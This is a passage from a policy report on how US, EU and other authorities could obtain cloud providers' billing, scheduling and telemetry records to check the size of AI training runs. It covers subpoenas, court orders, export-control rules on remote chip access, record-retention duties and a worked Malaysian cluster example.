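| 8 | 3,520 | About 38 days |

In either case, a customer with all 440 systems could have passed the EU figure within six weeks. But this estimate is based on an order, and the published details do not establish when the systems arrived, whether Apex ever used them, or whether they are among the 615. According to Reuters, the documents do not identify the end users, show whether Chinese companies had remote access, or show any hardware reaching China.

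### What is missing from every case

In every case, the public record lacks some of the facts a regulator would need to determine the size of a training run and attribute it to a developer.

| Case | Accelerators | Time in use | Kind of work | End customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli ministry on Azure | Not published | Not published | Storage and AI services | Known |
| Shenzhen University on AWS | Types only | Not stated, but limited by the price | Unspecified | Known from the tender |
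| University of Science and Technology of China | 4,000 A100s sought | Not reported | Unspecified | Known from the tender |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Not published | Shift offshore since April 2025 | Training, according to unnamed people | Named by the same people |
| Moonshot | Type only | Not published | "Likely" training, according to an official | Named by the official |
| Megaspeed and Apex | 440 and 615 systems | Not published | Not shown | Not shown |

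The documents are most informative about money and hardware, while nearly everything known about the purpose of the work comes from people. The time column has the fewest entries, although a provider could fill it more easily than any other column, using its billing system.

Nobody in these cases used billing records to determine the size of a training run, and there may be no public example of it yet. This is weak evidence about whether the records would be good enough, because Chinese companies could legally rent many of these chips abroad until November 2026. Providers therefore had little reason to add up a customer's accelerator-hours for a government, and even less to publish the total.

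## Who can demand the records, and under which law

A US cloud company that suspects a customer of hiding a training run cannot give the government that customer's records on suspicion alone. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer computing services to the public from knowingly giving customer records to a US government body unless an exception applies. The exceptions in the U.S. Code (2018) include the customer's consent, protection of the company's own rights or property, and an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Otherwise, officials must make a legal demand, and the type of demand determines which records they can get.

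The ban applies only to disclosures to federal and state bodies. On the usual reading, the Act would let a cloud provider give records of a customer's accelerator-hours to the European Commission, though the provider's contracts or European privacy law might forbid it.

### Possession, custody or control

A US demand for documents normally covers whatever is in the recipient's "possession, custody, or control". Control is the broadest of the three. Some federal courts test for it by asking whether the company has a legal right to obtain the records, and others ask only whether it could get them in practice.

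A parent that wholly owns a foreign subsidiary can usually order it to produce the records it keeps, so a US head office often has control of files in its own data centres abroad. A subsidiary can't normally give its parent orders, so a demand addressed to the subsidiary may cover much less. A separate local partner may be outside the provider's control.

For years it was unclear whether demands under the Stored Communications Act covered data stored abroad. In 2013 US investigators obtained a warrant for emails in a Microsoft account, and Microsoft refused to produce those it stored in Ireland. An appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* then asked the Supreme Court whether a provider had to disclose emails within its control even if it had chosen to store them abroad.

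Congress settled the question before the court could by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018, which added section 2713 to the U.S. Code. *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2021) requires a provider to meet its obligations to preserve or disclose customer communications and records in its possession, custody or control, whether they are inside or outside the United States.

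Under Section 2713 of the Stored Communications Act, a provider can't refuse to hand over data just because it is stored abroad, but the section gives investigators no new grounds to demand data. They still need the subpoena, court order or warrant that the rest of the Act requires, and the provider must be subject to US jurisdiction. The provider doesn't have to recreate telemetry it has already deleted.

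### What a subpoena reaches and what needs a judge

The Act has a short list of account details that officials can get with a subpoena, which a judge does not have to approve in advance. The subpoena can come from a grand jury, a trial or an agency that a federal or state statute authorises to issue one. The list includes:

- the customer's name and address;
- session times and durations;
- the start date, length and types of service;
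- the account number or assigned network address;
- the means and source of payment, such as a bank account number.

For other records about a customer, officials need a warrant, the customer's consent or an order under section 2703(d). To get the order, they must give a court "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. This is easier than showing probable cause for a warrant. Officials who obtain these records do not have to notify the customer.

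Congress wrote the list with telephones and internet log-ins in mind, so it is unclear whether it covers accelerator-hours. An investigator could argue that each rented machine has a session with a start and an end, and that the kind of machine is a type of service. If a court agreed, the investigator could subpoena enough information to add up the accelerator-hours. But the list does not include the quantity of a service or the amount charged. A cautious provider would probably insist on a court order, and no reported decision seems to settle the point.

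| Record | Likely minimum demand | Main reason or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Account name, start date, payment source | Subpoena | On the list |
| Kind of machine rented | Subpoena | Probably a type of service |
| Accelerator-hours | Court order | Start and end times may be on the list, but quantities are not |
| Scheduling logs | Court order | More detailed than ordinary session records |
| Telemetry linked to a customer | Court order | The request may be too large |
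| Electricity use of a whole site | Ordinary subpoena | Probably not a record about a particular customer |
| Code, training data and model files | Warrant in practice | These are the customer's contents |

A provider can change the legal category of telemetry by combining it with other records. A maintenance file that lists power readings by rack number may not be a record about any customer. Once the provider matches the racks to its allocation records, the file shows what one customer's machines were doing, and the case for requiring a court order is much stronger.

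A provider can also ask the court to cancel or narrow an order for "unusually voluminous" records. The two terabytes of readings that 10,000 accelerators might produce in 60 days could well qualify. An investigator would have a better chance with a request for daily energy totals and a few sample periods.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) gives customers only a weak argument that detailed telemetry should require a warrant rather than a court order. In that case, the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of phone-location records, although the Stored Communications Act required only an order. Detailed telemetry also shows activity over time, but it tracks a company's hardware rather than a person's movements. A foreign company operating abroad would have even less claim to US constitutional protection.

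The Stored Communications Act covers "computer storage or processing services" offered to the public, which fits ordinary accelerator rental. It is less clear whether a cluster built for one customer under a negotiated contract counts as a service offered to the public. If the Act did not apply, an ordinary subpoena could reach all the usage records. Section 2713, which extends the Act's disclosure duties to data stored abroad, would not apply either, but US courts were ordering companies to produce foreign documents under their control long before the CLOUD Act added that section.

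A US government body can request, without going to a judge, that a provider preserve records for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90. The provider must then keep the records it already has, including those it would routinely delete, but it does not have to start recording new telemetry.

### The export-control route

The Commerce Department can demand records without opening a criminal investigation. The *Enforcement* section of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Secretary of Commerce inspect and obtain books, records "and any other information" from anyone subject to the Act. The Secretary can also subpoena documents and witnesses and conduct investigations abroad "consistent with applicable law".

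In practice, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) encourages companies to cooperate voluntarily. If a company refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena and then ask a federal district court to enforce it. A company that disobeys the court can be punished for contempt.

These powers exist "in order to enforce" export-control law. BIS can use them to find out whether someone broke the rules without first proving a violation. Courts generally enforce a subpoena if the inquiry is within the agency's authority and the documents are reasonably relevant. But a general survey of large training runs, with no connection to export controls, would be hard to justify.

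The Stored Communications Act also complicates demands for records under export-control law. The Act lets a government body demand customer records "only when" it uses one of the listed methods. A Commerce subpoena appears to be an administrative subpoena, so it would get the account details but not the accelerator-hours. Commerce could reply that a cloud company that transfers controlled chips is also an exporter and has to open its export records to inspection.

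The same usage record might be both a customer record and an export record. The enforcement section does not specify which law would prevail, so a provider could reasonably ask a court to decide. If investigators suspect a wilful violation, which is a crime, prosecutors can avoid much of the dispute by seeking a section 2703(d) order.

The public may never learn about a successful request. Commerce cannot publicly release evidence from its investigations unless the Secretary decides that doing so is in the national interest. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can request the information, but the committee can disclose confidential material only if the full committee decides that withholding it would be against the national interest.

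### Which duty a misreported run would breach

To demand the records, an investigator must identify a law that the developer or provider may have broken. The United States has no general federal offence of misreporting a training run. Since the 2023 executive order was revoked, there appears to be no general duty to report a run's total compute.

A developer that knowingly gave a federal agency a false figure could be investigated under the federal false-statements law, which can apply even to a voluntary report if the false information is material. A company that misled investors about its computing could also face a securities investigation. But if a developer only understated the size of a training run in a blog post, there may be no offence to investigate.

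Export controls currently impose the clearest duty, but it covers a narrower group of customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, can require a licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. A German developer that hid the same amount of computing would not breach the rule.

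The law is less clear for earlier runs. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the bureau made "contestable" assertions about whether some earlier arrangements were already unlawful. A provider subpoenaed about a 2025 run might therefore dispute the bureau's authority as well as the amount of data it demanded.

| What happened | Law possibly broken | Access to the cloud company's usage records |
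|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company used a large cluster that required a licence, without one | US export controls | Commerce subpoena, or a court order in a criminal case |
| A developer knowingly gave a US agency a false figure | Federal false-statements law | Court order or warrant |
| A developer above 10^26 operations failed to publish required safety documents | California or New York law | Account details by subpoena; usage records with the customer's consent |
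| A developer above 10^25 operations failed to notify the European Commission | EU AI Act | No direct route under the AI Act |
| A developer understated a run in a blog post | Possibly none | Possibly none |

### State attorneys general

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train or begin training a model with more than 10^26 operations. They have to report serious safety incidents and publish certain information when they release the model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and also relies on the state's attorney general for enforcement.

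The records would help show that SB 53 applied to a developer. The law does not require developers to publish their total training compute. But if a developer claimed 8 × 10^25 operations and had used 2 × 10^26, it might have broken the law by failing to publish its framework. The law's compute threshold has no exception for computing abroad. If the developer had already published its framework because of another model, the attorney general would need to find a different breach, such as releasing the model without the required report.

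California's attorney general can subpoena documents in investigations within the state justice department's authority, and New York's can do so when investigating persistent fraud or illegality in business. Under the Stored Communications Act, a subpoena authorised by state statute can obtain the same basic account details as a federal one.

A section 2703(d) order requires a criminal investigation, but the penalties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act are civil. Unless the state also suspects a crime such as fraud, its attorney general probably cannot make a cloud company hand over records of accelerator-hours, even if the company is based in that state.

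The simplest alternative is to subpoena the developer. The Stored Communications Act restricts what the cloud provider can disclose but does not protect the developer's own copies, though the developer could have edited or deleted them. The attorney general could ask the developer to let the provider release the originals, then compare them with the developer's copies. A developer that wants to clear its name has good reason to agree. A developer with no business in the state may be difficult to subpoena.

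### Europe's tool for criminal cases

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, lets authorities in one member state send an order directly to a service provider's representative in another. Osler's *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* explains that the provider may have to produce or preserve electronic evidence regardless of where it stores the data. A production order normally gives the provider ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency.

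The Regulation sorts records into different categories than US law does. Its "subscriber data" category includes billing and payment data as well as the type and duration of a service, so a prosecutor could argue that it covers an invoice showing accelerator-hours. The argument is uncertain because the definition mentions billing in connection with a customer's identity. Scheduling logs and telemetry look more like "traffic data", which includes times, durations and other details of a service's use.

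A judge normally has to approve an order for traffic data that investigators want for more than identifying a user. The suspected offence must usually carry a maximum prison sentence of at least three years, with exceptions for certain crimes such as some cyber offences. Investigators can obtain subscriber data for a wider range of offences, and a prosecutor can approve the order.

Accelerator rental may also fall partly outside the Regulation, which covers a service that processes data for its users only if storage is a "defining component" of that service. This is easy to show for a general cloud account with files and databases, but a provider could dispute it for a contract that supplies only bare-metal accelerators. The Regulation would probably not cover a product that the company sells only outside the EU.

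Even if the service qualifies, the Regulation is for criminal proceedings. Failing to notify the European Commission about a large model can lead to an administrative fine, and the Commission's AI Office is not a criminal prosecutor, so it could not use a production order to check a developer's compute estimate. A national prosecutor investigating fraud or an export offence might obtain the same records, but would need their own criminal case.

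Information requests under the AI Act go to the model's provider (the company responsible for the model), not to the cloud company that supplied the machines.

### The order against OVHcloud

A Canadian case has tested the power of a government outside the EU to demand records from an EU cloud company. On 19 April 2024, the Ontario Court of Justice ordered France's OVHcloud and its Canadian subsidiary to give police account information and metadata linked to four IP addresses. The data were in France, Britain and Australia, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*. Police wanted them for a national security investigation and did not ask for the contents of communications.

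The subsidiary argued that it ran servers in Canada and had no access to the parent's global accounts. The parent argued that it did not operate in Canada and that French law prohibited disclosure. The parent offered to preserve the data while Canada requested them through its mutual legal assistance treaty with France. Under that treaty, French authorities would review the request and obtain the records themselves.

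The judge upheld the order against both companies. *What digital sovereignty?* (privacylawyer.ca, 2025) reports that the court found the subsidiary had enough possession or control, partly because it had helped police obtain information about an address in Germany. The court also found that it had jurisdiction over the parent because of the parent's "virtual presence" in Canada, citing the group's Canadian data centres and its description of itself as one global business. The judge accepted that the French law applied but saw little risk that France would enforce it.

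The Canadian lawyer who wrote the blog, and who advises companies on police demands, disagrees with nearly all of this. Craigslist, the company in the main precedent, had already agreed to comply if police obtained an order, whereas OVHcloud's parent rejected Canadian jurisdiction. In another case, a bank could control the foreign subsidiary that held the records, but OVHcloud's Canadian subsidiary had no such power over its French parent.

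The objection about control is persuasive, because subsidiaries have a reason to stop helping if a court treats past help as proof of control. But the judge's approach also has practical appeal, since a global cloud company could otherwise defeat local orders by keeping its account records in a separate company.

OVHcloud still had not complied with the order more than two years later. On 31 July 2026, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply and with obstruction of justice. Both companies deny wrongdoing. OVHcloud said French authorities had indicated that they could process a treaty request within weeks.

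For a compute investigation, the case is evidence that a court may claim authority over a foreign parent company, but much weaker evidence that the court will get the records. A US court that wanted OVHcloud's foreign usage data would face similar questions about jurisdiction and control, and the CLOUD Act would overcome only the objection that the data are stored abroad. The act has long been sensitive in France, where it provoked a political and popular backlash (Allison and Triolo 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*).

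According to Geist (2026), Canada's Bill C-22, if passed, would let courts authorise police to request subscriber information and transmission data directly from foreign platforms. Geist expects the bill to weaken privacy safeguards.

### From a US investigator to a cluster in Malaysia

Suppose a Singapore company rents 9,000 H100s in a US hyperscaler's Malaysian region from 1 March to 29 April 2027. The hyperscaler runs the site through a wholly owned subsidiary. On 3 May, an informant tells BIS that the tenant is a front for a Chinese AI developer and that nobody obtained an export licence.

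The investigator first identifies a possible breach. The cluster's chips have a total speed about 12 times the threshold at which the November 2026 rule begins to apply. The hyperscaler may not have known about the Chinese developer, but the front company could still be liable for hiding the developer's involvement, because the *Penalties* section of the export-control law in the U.S. Code makes it unlawful to cause a violation.

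That day, the investigator sends the hyperscaler's US head office a preservation request for billing lines, scheduling records and telemetry from the Malaysian cluster. The request protects existing records until 1 August, or until 30 October if the investigator renews it. Some telemetry may already be gone. If the provider keeps data for as long as AWS's CloudWatch does, one-minute readings remain for only about the last 12 days of the run.

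The investigator then subpoenas the provider for the account details. The provider supplies the Singapore company's name, the start date, the types of machine and the bank account used to pay for them. Bank records, which require a separate demand, show that the money came from the Chinese developer. These records support the informant's story.

Because the payments suggest a deliberate attempt to avoid the rule, the case becomes a criminal investigation. A federal prosecutor asks a court for a section 2703(d) order covering hourly accelerator use, the list of assigned machines and daily energy totals, and explains in the application why each is relevant. The prosecutor does not request code or model files, which would require a warrant.

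The billing records are already in the United States, so the provider can produce them quickly. The scheduling records are in Malaysia, but their location is no defence under section 2713, and the US parent can instruct its subsidiary to send them. Malaysian law might still forbid some disclosures. If so, the provider could ask the US court to weigh that conflict before enforcing the order.

The CLOUD Act has a procedure for such conflicts, but it would not help here. It applies only to demands for the contents of communications, and only when the conflict is with the law of a country that has a qualifying agreement with the United States. Malaysia has no such agreement. The provider would have to rely on older case law, under which courts consider the importance of the records, the interests of both countries and other ways to obtain the evidence. One such way is a request under the mutual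 legal assistance treaty between the United States and Malaysia, though this would probably take longer.

The provider's records show 12,960,000 accelerator-hours. That allows at most 4.6 × 10^25 operations at the H100's dense 16-bit peak, and an estimated 1.6 × 10^25 at 35 per cent utilisation. The investigator does not need that estimate for the export case, because the rule depends on how fast the hardware is and where the customer is headquartered. Telemetry might still matter if the developer claimed that the machines ran a shopping site's recommendation system, since the rule exempts such systems.

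The same figures would not help California's attorney general. Even at the H100's faster 8-bit peak, the cluster could have performed at most 9.2 × 10^25 operations, just below the SB 53 threshold. The run could still have exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25, but Commerce would have to decide whether it could share the evidence with the European Commission, which had no part in the US investigation.

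If the tenant had instead been a front for a French developer trying to avoid the AI Act, the US investigator would probably have had no export violation to pursue. Without some other suspected crime, the prosecutor could not have obtained the court order. The cloud company would still have had billing records of the same 12,960,000 accelerator-hours, but the Commission would have had to ask the developer about them.

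## Duties to keep records and report foreign customers

The legal demands described so far all begin only after an investigator suspects someone, when much of the telemetry may already be gone. A standing duty would require providers to keep certain records, or report certain customers, before any suspicion arose. The United States drafted such a duty in 2024 but does not appear to have brought it into force. Its 2026 rules instead control who may use exported AI chips, and produce records about cloud customers mostly as a by-product.

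### The 2024 proposal

On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that combined requirements from two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed in January 2021, directed the department to make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, mainly because hackers were renting American servers. Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed in October 2023, added a duty to report foreign customers' large AI training runs.

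The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have made providers check, before opening an account, whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. A beneficial owner was anyone who held at least 25 per cent of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. If any of them was foreign, the provider would have had to collect and verify names, addresses and payment details, and log the IP address and time of each visit to the account. Providers would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

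Those records identify the customer, but the proposal set no retention period for billing lines, scheduling logs or telemetry. A provider could therefore have complied in full and still deleted most of the evidence of what the customer did.

Foreign resellers would have had to run the same identity checks. If a US provider knew that a reseller had not fixed its failings, the provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. The checks would have helped identify developers whose accounts are in a reseller's name, but the developer's name would have stayed in the reseller's files until somebody requested it.

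Only information about large training runs would have gone to the government automatically. A provider would have had 15 days to report any transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. A foreign reseller would have had 15 days to report to its US provider, which would have had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. One of Commerce's examples of a reportable transaction was a US company investing in a foreign developer partly by giving it cloud credits. Covering this case is useful because credits may leave no bank transfer for an investigator to find.

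Each report would have included:

- the customer's name, addresses, ultimate owner and means of payment
- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- the expected start and completion dates
- the model of accelerator
- how the developer protected the trained model from theft, and any relevant security breaches in the past four years.

Nobody outside government has most of these facts for Alibaba, Moonshot or Megaspeed. But the list omits where the machines are. It includes the place "from which the training request originates", which could be an office in Paris even if the accelerators were in Malaysia. It also omits the number of accelerators, so officials could not have checked the estimated number of operations against the hardware without a follow-up request. The provider would have had 15 days to answer it.

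The figures would also have been forecasts. A provider could have filed its report soon after signing a contract, before most of the training run, and would have had to correct it only if it was inaccurate when filed. If the developer later doubled the length of the run, the original estimate could have stayed on file. A second report after the run, based on the final billing data, would have been better evidence.

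### When a provider would have had to report

The duty applied when a provider had "knowledge" of such a transaction. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company cannot escape the standard by deliberately choosing not to learn the facts. A provider that rented 50,000 accelerators to a foreign AI developer could hardly have claimed not to know. Commerce also wanted providers to certify each year which tools they used to detect large training runs, with a description of those tools.

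Which models counted was less clear, because Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately. Until it did, Executive Order 14110 provisionally covered models that needed more than 10^26 operations and were trained on a single-site cluster with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. Even at the H100's 8-bit peak, a cluster needs about 50,500 H100s to reach that speed. Heim and Egan's example of a run at the 10^26 threshold used 48,000 H100s for 60 days. A few more days would have taken that run past 10^26 operations, but its cluster would still have been slightly too small to meet the second condition.

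### Which sites and companies it covered

The proposal applied based on the nationality of the provider and the customer, not the location of the data centre. It defined a US provider as any "United States person" offering to rent out computing, including bare-metal machines. The definition of a US person included the foreign branches of American companies but did not mention foreign subsidiaries.

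A branch is part of the same legal entity as its head office, while a subsidiary is a separate company, usually formed under local law. Large providers often sign contracts through subsidiaries, as AWS does in Mexico. If such a subsidiary sold capacity obtained through an account with its parent, it would probably have been a foreign reseller under the proposal. If it owned the machines and sold time on them directly, it could have argued that it was neither a US provider nor a reseller.

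| Arrangement | Would the 2024 proposal have applied? |
|---|---|
| US company renting out its own machines in Malaysia to a French developer | Yes |
| Foreign branch of a US company | Yes |
| Foreign subsidiary selling its parent's capacity | Probably, as a reseller |
| Foreign subsidiary that owns the machines | Unclear |
| European cloud company with a site in Brazil | No |
| US company renting to a developer with only American owners | No |

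The last row is a large gap for anyone interested in training abroad, because a Californian developer could have trained in Malaysia at any scale without its cloud provider reporting it. Executive Order 14110 did require developers to report their own large models, but that again means relying on developers' own figures.

### Objections and the revoked order

Cloud companies and their trade groups had been objecting to identity checks since Commerce first sought comments on them in 2021. They expected high costs, worried about their customers' privacy, and warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States.

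These complaints have some merit because the draft was broad. The identity checks would have covered every foreign account, including free trials and a student's weekend rental of one small virtual machine. Providers with an approved anti-abuse programme could have sought an exemption from the checks, but not from reporting training runs. Providers would also have had to supervise resellers they did not own. Whether they had to report a training run depended partly on the model's size and capabilities, which a provider does not normally know.

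Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 but left his own 2021 order in place. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports but not the original basis for the identity checks. It weakened but did not remove the basis for the reseller checks, because the specific instruction on them was in Biden's order.

AGORA, a database of AI policy, still listed the proposal as "proposed" in March 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule since.

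### Checks on chips sold to China

In January 2026, BIS began considering applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. In return, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions on remote use.

An exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and submit it to BIS. These procedures must keep out military users, among others. The exporter must also list any intended remote users located or headquartered in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not transfer model weights (the parameters of a trained model) to anyone not named on the licence unless BIS authorises the transfer.

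The condition on weights comes close to regulating training. However, the list names only the users the buyer expected before the chips arrived. The rule does not require a later report on who used the machines, for how long, or how much they computed. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications, but does not say how. The rule also covers only exports from the United States to buyers in China and Macau, so it does not apply to a US cloud company's Malaysian region.

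For data centres elsewhere, BIS clarified a requirement from November 2023. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, wherever that company takes delivery. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this left companies unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that it did.

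A Chinese developer's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could rent them from somebody else. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, BIS concluded in 2009 that providing cloud computing was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The May guidance did not change that position, and it let genuine data-centre operators continue using the chips they had.

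### The rule of November 2026

BIS changed its position with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An agency can bring such a rule into force before considering public comments, and comments on this one are due by 19 January 2027. Its main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the site will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or the other listed places.

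According to Morrison Foerster, a change in how chips are used after delivery can also require a licence, even if the company that now holds them had no part in the original sale. For example, a Singapore company might need a licence if it bought chips for local customers and rented them to a Chinese developer two years later. A server is not exempt from the rule just because most of its parts are not American.

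Operators must count data centres together if the sites share resources, balance work between them and replicate data as a single whole. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts to show users of shops and social networks. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, "or face future export restrictions".

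This design partly addresses the cloud companies' complaint about losing customers. Under the 2024 proposal, a Chinese developer could have avoided the checks by moving from an American provider to a Singaporean one. The November rule is tied to the chips, so it applies to both providers.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency. BIS now has to interpret and enforce the rule.

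### What 12 million TPP means

TPP, or total processing performance, is the US export-control measure of a chip's speed. To calculate it, an exporter multiplies the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of binary digits in each number. For an H100 doing dense 16-bit arithmetic:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

A chip is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but the numbers are half as long, so speed multiplied by bit length is almost the same. Regulators therefore do not need to know which format the customer uses.

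The limit equals about 760 H100s, or about 300 Blackwell accelerators at the 2,500 trillion operations per second assumed earlier. Slightly more than four racks of 72 Blackwells would reach it. If the 440 systems in the Megaspeed records were racks of that kind, their combined capacity was more than 100 times the limit.

The usual formula converts this capacity into a year's computing at 40 per cent utilisation:

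760 × 989 trillion × 31,536,000 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations

That is just below the EU's 10^25 figure. The closeness may be a coincidence, and it depends on the number format and utilisation assumed.

A capacity limit also works differently from a limit on training compute. TPP is a speed, while training compute also depends on how long the customer kept going and how well the job ran. The following customers all use H100s in 16-bit format at 40 per cent utilisation:

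| H100s | Compared with the TPP limit | Time in use | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 8 per cent below | Two years | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 760 | At the limit | One year | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| 9,000 | About 12 times the limit | One week | 2.2 × 10^24 |

A Chinese customer with 700 accelerators would pass the EU figure in two years without the provider needing a licence, if it was the site's only customer from a listed country. Few developers would train one model for that long, so this may not matter much. The provider would need a licence for the customer with 9,000 accelerators even if that customer's run was only about a fifth of the EU figure, or if it trained nothing, because the limit applies to access and idle machines count towards it.

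A licence record would therefore be good evidence that a customer could use a large cluster, but not that it trained a large model. It is also unclear whether exceeding the limit always means that one customer is large, because the Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one passage of the rule to significant computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". If operators have to add their Chinese customers together, eight customers with 100 H100s each would be enough to exceed the limit.

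### Use or shipments

The November rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from China or the other listed places. To comply, a data centre has to know who is behind an account and how much capacity the account can use. It therefore has a strong reason to keep an up-to-date record of large Chinese customers, which most providers could compile from their existing allocation data.

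The operator therefore has a limited duty to know about use. It needs to know where the customer is headquartered and the customer's peak allocation, but it does not need to know accelerator-hours or utilisation. It has to look into the kind of work only if it wants to rely on the exemption for recommender systems. The rule's summary does not mention any duty to report operations or training runs.

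The rule does require some reports, but for different shipments. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. They are exempt if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and they meet certain reporting requirements. A US hyperscaler can therefore keep supplying its own Malaysian region without a licence.

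Morrison Foerster states that the exporter, reexporter or transferor makes these reports. This suggests the reports cover shipments rather than use, because a chip maker or server company would not have the data centre's usage records. A hyperscaler that ships chips to its own sites has both shipment and usage records, so it could report use if BIS required it.

Shipment reports would still help an investigator who needed an independent count of the accelerators at a site, as in the earlier example of an omitted cluster. Reports to BIS could provide that count for American-owned sites in five countries, but only for chips that arrived under the new rule.

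Licence applications may be more informative. An operator that wants to serve a large Chinese customer has to apply to BIS and describe the arrangement, and BIS can attach conditions to a licence, such as a quarterly statement of accelerator-hours. It is not yet known whether BIS will require such statements, since existing operators have until February to apply.

### How long providers must keep records

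No US or EU law appears to require cloud companies to keep accelerator telemetry for a set time. The general rules on business records cover invoices much better:

| Source of the duty | Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| US export regulations | Contracts, invoices, correspondence and financial records of controlled transactions | Five years |
| 2024 US proposal, not in force | Foreign customers' identity records | Two years after the account closes or the last use |
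| French commercial law | Accounting records and supporting documents | Ten years |
| German tax law | Invoices and similar vouchers | Eight years |
| Malaysian tax law | Business records | Seven years |
| Singaporean tax law | Business records | Five years |

Several years after a training run, an investigator should still be able to find its invoices, whether head office or the local subsidiary kept them. But an invoice with one line for a custom cluster would satisfy a tax inspector without showing how many accelerators ran each hour.

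The export duty could cover more records now that renting out chips can require a licence. A provider would probably have to keep records of how much capacity a Chinese customer held, since they show whether the provider needed a licence. The case that the duty covers power readings is much weaker. The November rule changes little for customers from countries not on the list.

European data-protection law, by contrast, lets a company keep personal data only for as long as it needs them. This limit affects log-in records more than records of accelerator-hours, which usually describe a company rather than a person.

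### The case for routine reports

Egan and Heim made the main case for standing duties in 2023, before the Commerce proposal. They took the idea from banks, which must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Their scheme would exempt ordinary customers by applying only above a threshold of computing, which regulators could adjust as technology changed. They argued that it would give governments early warning of sudden advances in AI and help them build the expertise to regulate it. Control over cloud access is also more precise than control over chip sales, since a provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and cut the customer off at any time.

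If a report were also filed within 15 days of the start of a run, investigators could request preservation while nearly all the one-minute readings still existed, even if the provider kept them no longer than CloudWatch does. The informant in the earlier Malaysian example came forward only after the run had finished.

The cost objection is weak against a scheme with a high threshold. Even if a thorough check cost $1 million, it would add only 0.3 per cent to the $350 million bill for a run like Heim and Egan's. The objection is much stronger against checks on every small foreign account, which would cost more in total and reveal almost nothing about large training runs.

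Individual privacy is also a smaller problem at that scale, and commercial secrecy matters more. A US hyperscaler that rented to a French developer would report the developer's training dates and approximate compute to the US government, possibly months before the developer announced the model. The developer might reasonably fear that the information would leak or that officials would pass it to American competitors. Limits on who could see the reports would help, but the developer would have to trust the US government to respect them.

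Some foreign developers would therefore probably move to other providers. How many is hard to predict, because few companies can supply tens of thousands of linked accelerators. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained at South-East Asian sites owned and run by non-Chinese companies, which suggests that American hyperscalers are not the only option. A duty that applied to the chips wherever they were, like the November rule, would be harder to avoid, though it would not cover developers who switched to Chinese accelerators. Similar duties in Europe and Asia would also reduce the incentive to move, which is why Egan and Heim wanted the United States to seek international agreement.

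In the US, the Stored Communications Act also limits providers' disclosure of customer records to the government, and a regulation cannot override those limits. A provider could have challenged the 2024 reporting duty on this ground. Providers could address this by making the customer's consent to disclosure a condition of very large contracts. Congress could settle the matter more securely by putting the reporting duty in a statute.

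### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a narrower change, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote access to sensitive technology much as it controls physical exports. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version in January 2026. The vote was 369 to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a blog post by the data-centre company Introl.

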